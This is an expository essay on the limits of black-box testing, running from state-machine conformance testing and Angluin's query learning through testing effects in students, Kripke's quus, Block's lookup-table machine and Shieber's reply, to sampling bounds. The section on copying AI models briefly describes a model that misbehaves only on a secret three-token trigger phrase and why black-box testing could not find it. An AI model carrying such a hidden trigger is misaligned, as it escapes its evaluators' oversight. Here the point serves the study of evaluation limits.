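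Fourteen yes-or-no answers would be enough to separate 10,000 codes if the evaluator could ask questions such as whether the first digit is below five. But she can only try codes on the lock, and all failed attempts look alike. Each failure rules out a single code, so she may need 9,999 attempts to learn the right one. The number of tests needed can therefore be hundreds of times the minimum given by the counting bound.

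Engineers usually have the easier problem of checking whether a device conforms to a specification, which is a diagram of how it should work. Soucha describes a faulty turnstile in which a second coin locks the bar again. Three short tests, each starting with a reset to the initial state, cover every transition in the specification: push; coin, coin; and coin, push. The faulty turnstile passes all three because none checks which state the second coin leads to.

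A better set has two tests, "coin, push, push, push" and "coin, coin, push". The last push of the second test reveals the fault, because the bar should be free but is locked. According to Soucha, these two tests are enough to catch any wrong transition. Adding a third test, a single push from the initial state, also catches a turnstile that starts out unlocked but is otherwise correct. If the device has at most two states, passing all three tests, a total of eight inputs, proves that it works as specified.

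The proof fails if there may be more states. A turnstile that jams after the third coin in a row would pass all three tests, because none of them uses more than two coins. Allowing for k extra states may multiply the work by dᵏ, where d is the number of inputs, because the extra states might form a combination lock. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out that testers usually have no sensible way to keep k small. One more yes-or-no variable can double a program's number of states. For a specification with 20 states and two inputs, that could mean 20 extra states and 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much work.

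Without a limit on how many states a machine might have, no finite set of tests can show that it meets its specification. Vaandrager and Melse prove this with a simple case. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine could behave as specified for the first N inputs and differently after that, and it would pass every test. Moore's version is more general. For any experiment on a machine, some other machine would have produced the same result, even though a different experiment would tell the two apart. As Fields puts it, observations can set a lower limit on the number of states a system has, but never an upper one.

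This is a different problem from equivalent states. A long enough run of coins would expose any particular turnstile that jams, but every test would miss a turnstile that jams one coin after the test ends.

### Bounds, resets and teachers

These results are less discouraging when the evaluator can make some assumptions about the subject. If the device has no more states than the specification and a reset reliably returns it to its initial state, a method developed independently by Vasilevskii and Chow can check it against the specification. The number of inputs the test needs grows at worst in proportion to dn³, where d is the number of different inputs the device accepts and n is the number of states. For 100 states and ten different inputs, that is about ten million, which is far too many for a human examinee but manageable for fast software. Yannakakis explains that without a reset, the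 tester can still confirm that the device has the right state diagram but may be unable to confirm which state it started in.

In 1964 Hennie called for further work to make testing practical when the number of states might increase appreciably. Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a weaker assumption, that every extra state lies within k inputs of a state the tester knows how to reach. They prove that two established methods of generating tests already cover all such devices. For the turnstile, suppose the tester can reach the initial state and the state after one coin, and k is 3. Twenty-three different input sequences start with a route to one of these states and continue for at most three more inputs, so the device could have as many as 23 states. Tests designed for devices with up to five states would still catch any fault in it.

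The assumption excludes long combination locks, whose last states are many inputs away from anything the tester can reach. Testing alone cannot rule out such locks, so the tester needs other grounds for the assumption, such as knowledge of how the device was built.

Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) instead gives the evaluator, called the learner, a teacher who answers questions about the unknown machine. The machine accepts some strings of letters and rejects others. The learner can ask whether it accepts a particular string, or propose a complete diagram of it. The teacher responds to a proposed diagram by either confirming it or supplying a counterexample, a string that the diagram gets wrong.

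The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through an example of a four-state machine that accepts a string of a's and b's if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner first proposes a diagram with one state that rejects everything, and the teacher responds with the counterexample bbb. The learner asks about related strings to find where her diagram went wrong, which gives her a second state. Her new diagram still rejects everything, so the teacher responds with bbb again. This gives her a third state, her own questions then uncover a fourth, and her next diagram is correct.

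Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner never has to propose more diagrams than the machine has states. If there are n states and d letters, and the longest counterexample has c letters, she also needs at most

n²(1 + d) + n log₂ c

questions about individual strings. For the example this is 48 + 6.3, or about 54.

The result is consistent with the combination lock, which can require dⁿ⁻¹ attempts, because the learner here has a teacher. If the learner proposes that a lock never opens, the teacher's counterexample is the combination. An evaluator without such a teacher has to look for counterexamples by testing, which can again take exponentially many attempts. Few evaluators have a teacher who already knows the whole diagram, although users who report failures after a system is released supply some counterexamples.

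### How tests change people

Moore's theorem on the starting state depends on the test changing the subject. There is good evidence that tests change people too. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students study two short passages, then reread one and write down what they could recall of the other, without feedback. Students who took a final test five minutes later remembered 81 per cent of the passage they had reread and 75 per cent of the one they had been asked to recall. Those who took it a week later remembered 42 per cent of the reread passage and 56 per cent of the other.

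A second experiment divided 180 students into groups. Each student spent four periods on a single passage, either studying it or trying to recall it, and took a final test five minutes or a week later:

| Four periods | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Study four times | 83% | 40% |
| Study three times, recall once | 78% | 56% |
| Study once, recall three times | 71% | 61% |

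Students who had tested themselves most did worst after five minutes and best after a week. Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, combined 159 such comparisons and found that testing had an average advantage of half a standard deviation.

A teacher therefore cannot test a student today to find out how much she would remember next week without that test. Roediger and Karpicke got round this by testing different students after different delays. If students are assigned to groups at random, one group's results show roughly how another group would have done under the same treatment. This is a reasonable substitute for copies of the same student when estimating averages, but it doesn't reveal what any particular student would have remembered if she had spent the time differently.

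People also tend to score higher when they retake ability tests. *Effects of Practice on Aptitude and Achievement Test Scores* (Kulik, Kulik and Bangert, 1984) reviewed 40 studies and found an average gain of 0.42 standard deviations when people retook the identical test and 0.23 when they took a parallel version with different questions. *Retesting in Selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations across 107 samples totaling 134,436 people. *Retest Effects in Cognitive Ability Tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies and found a gain of about a third of a standard deviation on the second attempt and about half a standard deviation by the third, with little improvement after that. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, those gains are about 5 and 7.5 points.

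The larger gain on identical tests suggests that people remember some of the questions, and the gain on parallel versions suggests that they also learn how to take that kind of test. But the first attempt may not cause all of the improvement. People may study between tests, and those who choose to retake a test after an unusually bad day would probably do better anyway. Randomly assigning one group to take only the later test would separate these explanations.

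It is also unclear how much of the gain is in the ability the evaluator wants to measure. In *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests* (2007), te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier analysed 64 studies in which people retook sets of intelligence tests. The more closely a test was related to general intelligence, the smaller the gain, with a correlation of −1.00 after statistical corrections. This suggests that practice changed people's states by making them better at the tests, but did little for their general intelligence.

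These studies show that tests change people, but not that the changes destroy information as they do in Moore's machine. If a first test raised everyone's score by exactly four points, an evaluator could subtract four and recover the original scores. Information is lost only when people who began in different states give the same answers and end up in the same state. Suppose an examiner asks two students to add the numbers from 1 to 100. One already knows the shortcut of multiplying 50 by 101, and the other discovers it while solving the problem. Both write 5,050 and know the shortcut from then on. No later problem about adding numbers will show which student knew it beforehand.

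But the examiner could also ask the students. Moore's machine has only four states and cannot store where it started, whereas the second student probably remembers discovering the method. She may also have taken longer, which the examiner could see if the record included times. So states probably merge less completely in people than in Moore's machine. How much an evaluator can recover depends on the subject's memory and candour and on what the evaluator recorded.

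### Copying and restarting an AI model

Moore also considered experiments on several copies of a machine, all starting in the same state. With two copies, the evaluator can identify the starting state, which his theorem rules out for a single copy. She gives input 0 to one copy and input 1 to the other. If the machine started in state 1, the copies then show 1 and 0; if in state 2, 0 and 0; and if in state 3, 1 and 1. For any known machine with n states, no two of them equivalent, n − 1 copies are enough, because she can use each new copy to rule out at least one candidate.

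Physicists have compared Moore's theorem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more precisely we determine a particle's position, the less precisely we can determine its momentum. The comparison extends to copying, since nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state, and a teacher cannot duplicate a student. But an AI developer can duplicate a model exactly. A language model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same while people use it, and within a conversation its answers depend on those weights, the text so far and some randomness. Starting a new conversation with no memory of the old one therefore reliably resets the model.

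This is an advantage over testing people. An evaluator can ask two questions in one order in one conversation and in the opposite order in another. She can also ask the same question a thousand times from the same starting point to estimate how likely each answer is. A fixed model has no practice effect, so taking a test will not improve its later scores unless someone trains it on the questions in the meantime.

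Copies don't help with equivalent states, because a difference that never shows in one copy won't show in any of them. Copies can split the work of opening a combination lock, but they don't reduce the total. For example, a model might misbehave only when its prompt contains a secret phrase of three *tokens*, the words or pieces of words in which it processes text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible phrases. Enough copies to try a million phrases a second would need about four years to try them all, and a phrase one token longer would take about 200,000 years. An evaluator who could inspect the training data or the weights might find the phrase much sooner, but that would no longer be black-box testing.

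Resets also have drawbacks. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* notes that each reset may require human intervention, and that resets split a test into shorter sequences, which may make the test less likely to find faults that involve extra states. The turnstile that jams after the third coin would pass every test that resets it after two. Similarly, an evaluator who starts a new conversation for every question won't learn how a model behaves after two hundred exchanges.

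Some AI systems change as people use them. An agent may keep notes from one task to the next, and a developer may continue to train a model on its recent work. The first test can then affect the second. An evaluator can avoid this by saving the weights, the notes and any files the agent relies on, and starting each test from the saved copy. But she needs access to all of these, and she can't undo what the agent has done outside the system, such as sending an email that someone has since read.

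An evaluator who can only reach a model through a company's online service has less control, because she has to trust that the company hasn't replaced or updated the model between her questions. Fields argues that no finite series of observations, however alike, can prove that the same system produced all of them. A version number from the company helps, but it is evidence from outside the test. Even if she has a perfect copy of an agent, her results apply to the agent as it was when the copy was made. After a month of new notes and further training, the agent people are using may be in a state she has never tested.

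## Two thought experiments: the odd adder and the lookup table

A turnstile can work throughout a test and jam just after it ends. Two philosophical thought experiments raise the same problem for subjects that add numbers or hold conversations. They also suggest what an evaluator would have to assume to rule out such *rivals*, meaning other states that would have produced the same record.

### Plus and quus

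Suppose a clerk has added many pairs of numbers, all of them smaller than 57. Someone now asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic objects that, given what the clerk has always meant by "plus", he should have said 5. The example comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where the person adding is Kripke himself. According to the sceptic, the word has stood all along for a different operation, *quus*:

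- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but denies that the clerk's word meant addition. The clerk's past answers can't settle the dispute, because they fit both rules. Even a clerk who had given the right sum for all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 would have the same record as someone following quus.

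The new question separates addition from this version of quus. But an answer of 125 rules out only the versions with a threshold of 68 or less in place of 57, so the version with 69 remains possible. A question about a number in the millions would rule out millions of versions but leave those with higher thresholds. A rule can also differ from addition without any threshold. Suppose the clerk adds correctly except for one ordered pair of numbers below 1,000. There are a million such pairs, so an examiner who tries 500 at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the exception.

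The lesson for testing is that any finite set of answers fits many rules. Kripke's sceptic goes much further. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* sets out the sceptic's argument with two premises: no facts about the clerk determine that he means addition rather than quaddition by "+", and if no facts determine this, then it is not true that he means addition. The sceptic concludes that it is not true that he means addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the clerk may appeal to any fact he likes, including his private thoughts, and that the sceptic grants him perfect memory of them all. The sceptic is asking whether there is anything to know about which rule the clerk follows, not just how anyone could know it.

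Philosophers still dispute this conclusion, and Kripke put it forward only as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke". The claim about limited testing doesn't depend on it. An evaluator has only the record, and many rules would fit that record even if a definite fact settled which one the clerk followed. The sceptic's conclusion would be awkward for the claim, which assumes that the subject has an exact state that testing fails to reveal.

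### Dispositions and simplicity

One reply to the sceptic is to consider what the clerk *would* have said as well as what he has said. On the dispositional view, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers when asked. If the clerk would have answered 125 had someone asked him in the past, he didn't mean quus.

Kripke answers that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that the clerk would die before the questioner finished reading them out. His dispositions therefore fit both addition and *skaddition*, which agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for him to handle and gives 5 for the rest. Nobody knows what the clerk would do with a larger brain and a longer life, and he might go insane, so a defender cannot assume that he would then give the right sum. A defender also cannot assume that the clerk would give the sum if he had the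 means to carry out his intentions, because what he intends is the point in dispute.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6 seems to be adding badly. But if we infer what he means from his answers alone, we have to conclude that he is following some other rule correctly. Kripke thinks nearly all the objections to this view reduce to one, which is that a disposition describes what a person will say, whereas a meaning should determine what he ought to say.

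An evaluator can ignore most of this. If she wants to know whether the clerk will add up customers' bills correctly, she cares about his dispositions for sums of ordinary size, and for those sums skaddition is as good as addition. But she can't learn those dispositions from the dispositional reply. She has his answers only to the questions she asked, and has to infer the rest.

Simplicity seems to give her a better reason to prefer addition, since quus needs a special clause and addition does not. Kripke's response, as *The paradox and the solution* (2020) explains, is that simplicity can guide us only towards facts that are already there. We can't observe electrons directly, so we choose the hypothesis that explains our observations most simply. A being who could observe electrons directly would not need to rely on simplicity. Similarly, simplicity might help us guess what the clerk means,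 but it can't tell us what makes it true that he means addition.

This is a strong answer to someone who uses simplicity to refute the sceptic. But the evaluator can still use simplicity, because her position is like the physicist's. She assumes that the clerk has some settled way of responding and wants to know which one is most probable.

*A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* combines the two replies. It proposes that someone means addition if he is disposed to give the correct sum for all numbers he could in principle grasp, and addition is the simplest function that fits those answers. The second condition is meant to exclude skaddition. A sceptic could still ask what makes the simplest function the one the person means.

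An evaluator's preference for simple rules is part of her prior. If she thinks addition is 1,000 times as probable as quus before the test, she should still think so after any number of correct sums of numbers below 57. She may be justified in dismissing quus, but her justification comes from what she already knew about clerks, such as that schools teach them addition.

A tester should be more careful with software, where rules like quus do occur. A program that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, one of them for the sign, may add correctly up to 2,147,483,647 and then return −2,147,483,648 when 1 is added. A tester who knows how computers store numbers will try a sum near that limit, which may never occur to someone who knows only that addition is the simpler rule.

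### Block's lookup table

One more question can expose any particular version of quus. The machine in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is harder to detect, because it responds well to every question that can be asked in the time allowed.

Block's argument concerns the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block supposes that the test lasts an hour. People can type only finitely many conversations in that time, so a large, well-funded team could in principle list all those in which one party's remarks are sensible. To keep those remarks consistent, the team might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would have.

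The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them, and so on. A tidier version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each remark the judge could make at each point in the conversation, until the hour ends.

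Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of every clever thing it prints. The argument has five steps:

1. In a test of fixed length, a judge can make only finitely many different sequences of remarks.
2. So a finite table could contain a sensible reply at every point in every possible conversation.
3. A machine using this table would be able to reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed.
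4. The machine would not be intelligent.
5. So the ability to reply sensibly throughout such a test is not sufficient for intelligence.

Step 4 is the most open to dispute. Block supports it with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. His play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence that he is good at chess. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had arisen by cosmic accident, because it only looks things up.

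The argument about testing needs only the first three steps and the fact that the machine and Aunt Bertha are in different states, which they plainly are by Laufer and colleagues' rule. Block admits he hasn't quite shown that the machine could match a real person, but suggests that the programmers could use a psychological theory to work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say. If they also reproduced how often she would give each reply, no conversation of an hour or less could tell the machine from her.

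### Why the length matters

A lookup table made for an hour's conversation has no reply stored for the sixty-first minute. For any given length of test, some table would pass, but no finite table can pass tests of every length. Block therefore considers the objection that a judge should choose the length at random, so that the programmers can't know how much to store.

He replies that people have limits as well. Nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years, so the programmers' table only has to cover a conversation as long as a human life. If the judge kept going beyond that, a person would fail too. This is a good reply if there is no limit on the table's size.

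Block also roughly estimates the machine's size. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argues that the machine need only be logically possible, because his opponents define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

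That seems right, but an evaluator is judging an actual machine rather than defending a definition, so she can use everything she knows about what machines can be like.

### Shieber's reply

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber takes this approach in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and calculates how long a test it could pass in a universe like ours. Each extra word multiplies the number of conversations the table must cover, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the test, and the longest test it can pass grows only with the logarithm of its size.

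The estimate is generous to the machine:

- Below about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length, physics allows no storage of information. One bit in every cube of that width makes 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre.
- The region of the universe that could affect any one place is at most 15 billion light-years across. A light-year is about 10¹⁶ metres, so the volume is less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres.
- Multiplying these figures gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.
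- The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 664, which Shieber rounds to 670. Because English is so predictable, it carries only about one bit per character, or five per word. The table therefore runs out after some 140 words.
- At 200 words a minute, 140 words take 42 seconds.

Even a large error in the estimate of how many bits the universe can hold would hardly matter. If it could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover only about 800 words, or four minutes of conversation. Block's own figures allow less variety per word but give a similar result. With 10¹⁵ sensible choices for each sentence, there are 10²¹⁰ conversations of fourteen sentences, so a table with 10²⁰⁰ entries would fail a little over eight minutes into his hour-long test.

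In calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber redid the estimate with more precise figures and got 36.6 seconds. Much of a table the size of the universe would be useless, because its contents couldn't reach the judge in time even at the speed of light. Allowing for this reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would cover 5.6 seconds. These times count only the words that the table must anticipate. If it stores a single reply to each remark, those are the judge's words. A real conversation would also need time for the replies, but even doubling the limits would leave a very short test.

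The judge will hold only a few conversations, though, and the table might happen to contain those. Shieber deals with this by comparing the Turing test to an *interactive proof*, a procedure in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions, with a small and calculable chance of error. Suppose someone claims that two large networks have different structures. A questioner secretly picks one network, shuffles its points without changing how they are connected, and asks which network it was. If the structures were the same, the claimant could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

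The same reasoning applies to ability in conversation. If a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling more than three-quarters of k conversations chosen at random is less than e^(−k/16). That chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Block's table would handle far fewer than half. If the judge's part is 200 words long, or 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ likely versions of it. A table with 10²⁰⁰ entries covers at most one in 10¹⁰¹ of them, so it would almost certainly fail even a single randomly chosen conversation.

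The judge's questions must be unpredictable for this to work. Shieber points out that if a judge asks only about subjects she knows the programmers have prepared the machine for, she will get an impressive transcript but no evidence that the machine can talk about anything else.

### What an assumption about storage can exclude

Shieber's judge rules out the lookup table without looking inside the machine. She combines the record with an assumption that the machine is *compact*, meaning that it does not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Her conclusion depends on that assumption, which is very safe here because a table for a long enough conversation would have to be larger than the universe.

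An evaluator can often assume a much tighter limit. A machine with one terabyte of storage has 8 × 10¹² bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 43. A complete table of conversations on such a machine would, by Shieber's method, run out after about nine words. Evaluators can also use ordinary limits on human memory. A child could memorise the 100 products in the multiplication table up to 10 × 10, so correct answers there don't rule out memorisation. But there are 8.1 × 10¹¹ ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so if she correctly multiplies several pairs chosen at random, her teacher can be confident that she has not memorised all the answers.

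Limiting what the subject stores does not rule out outside help either. Shieber gives a six-line program that can pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge is talking to a person, so the replies are sensible however long the conversation lasts. To rule out this program, the evaluator needs to know that the subject is isolated, or at least that nobody else is testing it at the same time.

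A storage limit does not rule out quus either. A programmer can turn an addition program into a quus program by adding one line, and almost any machine that has room for addition has room for that line too. Even a subject with 1,000 bits of storage could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, different contents. A storage limit rules out the states that need too much room, while a preference for simplicity makes some of the remaining states more probable than others. An evaluator who wants to dismiss Block's table and quus therefore needs both assumptions, and may have much better evidence for one than for the other.

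Shieber acknowledges that the reply defeats only Block's argument, and that some other argument might still show that passing a Turing test is insufficient for intelligence. Block describes several machines that need no enormous table. One simulates a particular person by calculating the movements of every particle in her body. Others simulate her neurons or her psychological processes. Such a machine would continue the conversation by solving the same equations again, so a longer test would not require exponentially more storage.

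Block thinks these simulators are arguably unintelligent, but concedes that his argument is incomplete. The claim is less obvious for them than for the lookup table, because simulating someone's neurons involves much more than looking up her replies. Whether or not Block is right, a perfect simulator and the person it simulates are in different states, and no conversation would reveal the difference to an evaluator.

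Block suggests a more realistic hybrid that combines a relatively small number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA picked out key words such as "father" and turned people's statements into questions. It did not understand what they typed, but Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block argues that a hybrid might do as well as most people, who also misread questions, ramble and lose interest during a long test.

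*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects to this kind of move and requires the table to be exhaustive, without the help of vaguely imagined tricks. That rule is reasonable in a debate about Block's original machine, but builders of real machines don't have to follow it. A hybrid can store answers to the questions judges usually ask and generate the rest on the spot. Longer and less predictable conversations would probably expose a crude hybrid, but Shieber's calculation does not give a length by which every hybrid must fail.

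## Learning a property without learning the state

An employer who hires Kripke's clerk to add up customers' bills needs to know only whether he is in one of the many states that produce correct bills, not whether he follows addition or skaddition. Evaluators are usually in the same position. A short test can establish many properties of a subject even when its exact state remains unknown.

### When a test settles a property

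Suppose chance plays no part, so each state produces exactly one record of a given test and belongs to exactly one cell. A test *settles* a property if the evaluator can always tell from the record whether the subject has it. A test settles a property if and only if no cell contains both a state with the property and one without it.

To prove this, suppose first that there are no mixed cells. Before the test, the evaluator can mark each possible record "yes" if the states that produce it have the property and "no" if they lack it. The mark on the record she observes is then always the correct verdict. Now suppose there is a mixed cell, like the one shared by a student who can multiply and a student who has memorised the quiz. Both students produce the same record, so she must give them the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

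The proof does not depend on the number of states. Suppose an examiner asks a learner driver to read a number plate 20 metres away. The learners who succeed are in an enormous number of different states, but all of them can read that plate at that distance in that light. Some of them see badly at dusk, so the test does not show whether a learner can see well enough to drive at night.

If every set of states counts as a property, Laufer and colleagues are right that evaluators generally can't assess one perfectly. A 20-item quiz on the multiplication table has 2²⁰ cells, so it settles 2 to the power 2²⁰ properties, one for each way of marking the cells yes or no. But the 2¹⁰⁰ states have 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ properties, and the quiz leaves nearly all of them unsettled. Nearly all of those are arbitrary lists of states that nobody would want to test for. Evaluators usually choose a property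 first and then write a test for it. A hard-to-discern difference between two states prevents them from settling that property only if one state has the property and the other lacks it.

Even a natural property can take many questions to determine. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a student knows at least half of the 100 facts in the table. If the student has answered 49 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, the result depends on the last question. No test with fewer than 100 questions, even an adaptive one, can determine this property for every student. On larger subjects, the teacher can save a lot of work by accepting an estimate with a known margin of error.

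### Estimating a success rate

Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random, each independently of the others, from all the tasks the subject is meant to handle. Let p be the subject's success rate, meaning the probability that it handles a randomly drawn task correctly. The subject's state may be extremely complicated, but if the results on separate tasks are independent, it affects the number of correct answers only through p. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, then limits the chance that the proportion of correct answers in the test, p̂, is far from p:

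P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points, ε is 0.05. The right-hand side is at most 5 per cent if n is at least ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²), or 737.8. So 738 tasks are enough to estimate the success rate to within 5 points with 95 per cent confidence.

The bound holds for every p between 0 and 1, and therefore for every state, so the number of states doesn't matter. The evaluator also doesn't need a prior, whereas the ALEKS program does. The number of possible tasks doesn't matter either. For example, an evaluator could estimate how often someone correctly multiplies pairs of six-digit numbers by testing them on 738 pairs drawn at random. For the 100 facts in the multiplication table, asking all of them would be quicker.

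Greater precision costs much more than greater confidence:

| Margin of error | Tasks for 95% confidence | Tasks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 265 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 |

These numbers are conservative. Under the usual normal approximation, 385 tasks are enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The approximation is accurate for large samples unless p is close to 0 or 1.

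When chance affects the answers, some subjects will be too close to a pass mark to classify reliably. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent on 738 tasks. A subject with a true success rate of 95 per cent or more will fail at most 2.5 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 85 per cent or less will pass at most 2.5 per cent of the time. But a subject whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent will pass about half the time, even on a longer test.

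The evaluator can use the same answers to estimate many properties, such as how often they are correct, polite or under 100 words long. The chance that at least one of M estimates is off by more than ε is at most M times the chance for a single estimate, so she needs ln(40M) / (2ε²) tasks to have 95 per cent confidence in all of them. To estimate every property to within 5 percentage points, she needs 2,120 tasks for 1,000 properties and 3,501 for a million.

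### When no failures appear

A margin of 5 points is too wide when even one failure in a hundred would be too many. If a subject fails a proportion q of tasks, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 4.9 per cent. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 tasks can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. More generally, if there are no failures in n tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate at the same confidence level is about 3/n.

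Completing 300 tasks without a failure doesn't show that the subject never fails. A subject that fails once in every 200 tasks would still have a 22 per cent chance of completing all 300. To put an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, the evaluator would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Needing that many tests is a serious difficulty for AI systems that people use millions of times a day.

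The 95 per cent describes how often the method works, not the probability that a particular subject's failure rate is below 1 per cent. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 subjects, all of which fail 2 per cent of the time. About two of them will complete 300 tasks without a failure, and she will wrongly conclude that their failure rates are below 1 per cent. She needs a prior to find the probability that the conclusion is true of a given subject.

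### What the sample has to be like

These calculations assume that the tasks come from the intended use, that the subject does not change and that the results are independent. A driving test does not meet the first assumption well. The examiner chooses roads near the test centre during working hours, while the candidate may go on to drive for fifty years on motorways, in snow and with noisy children in the car. The calculations cannot show how safely he will drive in those conditions, no matter how many junctions he handles well in the test.

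People also tire and learn over 738 tasks, so their success rate may change during the test. A fixed AI model that starts a new conversation for each task satisfies the assumption of a constant success rate much better.

Answers may not be independent when questions share material. Suppose a reading test asks ten questions about each of 74 passages, and a student gets all ten right if they understand the passage and all ten wrong if they don't. The test produces 740 answers but only 74 independent results, so the margin of error is about 16 points instead of 5.

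### Predicting individual answers

An evaluator can't tell from a success rate which tasks the subject will get right. In quantum physics, though, someone can predict most individual results without coming close to learning the state.

A *qubit* is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and a full description of the state of n qubits requires about 4ⁿ numbers. A yes-or-no measurement reveals very little of this, because the state determines only the probability of a "yes". Physicists therefore prepare many copies of the state and measure each one. Aaronson notes in *The Learnability of Quantum States* (2007) that one group needed 656,100 experiments to reconstruct the state of eight calcium ions. Learning an arbitrary state of a thousand particles this way would take longer than the age of the universe.

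Aaronson asks for less. An experimenter draws m yes-or-no measurements at random from some distribution and estimates the probability of a "yes" for each. She then chooses any state, called the *hypothesis*, whose probabilities match the true ones to within γε/7 on all m measurements. Aaronson proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis will be accurate to within γ on all but a fraction ε of the measurements in that distribution, provided that

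m ≥ (K / γ²ε²) × [(n / γ²ε²) × log²(1/γε) + log(1/δ)]

where K is a constant. If the permitted errors stay the same, the number of measurements grows only in proportion to n. Going from 10 qubits to 20 makes a full description about a million times longer, but it roughly doubles the number of measurements that the theorem requires. Small errors are very expensive, however. If γ and ε are both 0.1, the factor 1/γ⁴ε⁴ is 100 million. Aaronson admits that this is impractical and proves another version in which the errors matter much less, although the number of measurements grows slightly faster with n.

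The hypothesis can be very different from the true state. If the experimenter draws measurements uniformly from all those possible, she might wait billions of years for one that distinguishes the true state from complete randomness, so she can predict her results well by assuming the state is completely random. Similarly, someone who predicts that every code will fail on a combination lock with 10,000 codes will be right about 9,999 of them, but still won't know which code opens the lock.

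The proof uses a limit on how much information people can retrieve from qubits. Suppose someone stores k bits in n qubits so that anyone can read whichever bit they choose with an error rate of at most p. Ambainis and colleagues had shown that n must be at least (1 − h(p)) × k, where h is the same function as in Fano's inequality. With a 10 per cent error rate, 100 qubits can store at most 188 bits. The answers to different measurements therefore can't all vary independently, so an experimenter can learn something about the rest from the answers she has seen.

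Blumer and colleagues showed a similar result in ordinary learning theory in 1989. When the number of possible hypotheses is finite, any hypothesis that fits enough random data will probably predict most future data. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Aaronson presents this as a modern response to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of why seeing 500 black ravens is any reason to expect the next one to be black. In practice, people consider far fewer hypotheses than they could conceive of, so they need less data. An evaluator who gives equal weight to every rule like quus loses this advantage.

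The same reasoning shows that a fixed benchmark can work for every sufficiently small program. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits. A program that fails more than 10 per cent of tasks has a chance of at most 0.9ᵐ of getting m random tasks right. The chance that any such program gets them all right is therefore at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.9ᵐ, which is less than 5 per cent if m is about 6,600. With 95 per cent confidence, every 1,000-bit program that gets all these tasks right also gets at least 90 per cent of the whole stock right, even if its programmer has seen the benchmark. Aaronson proves a comparable result for quantum programs.

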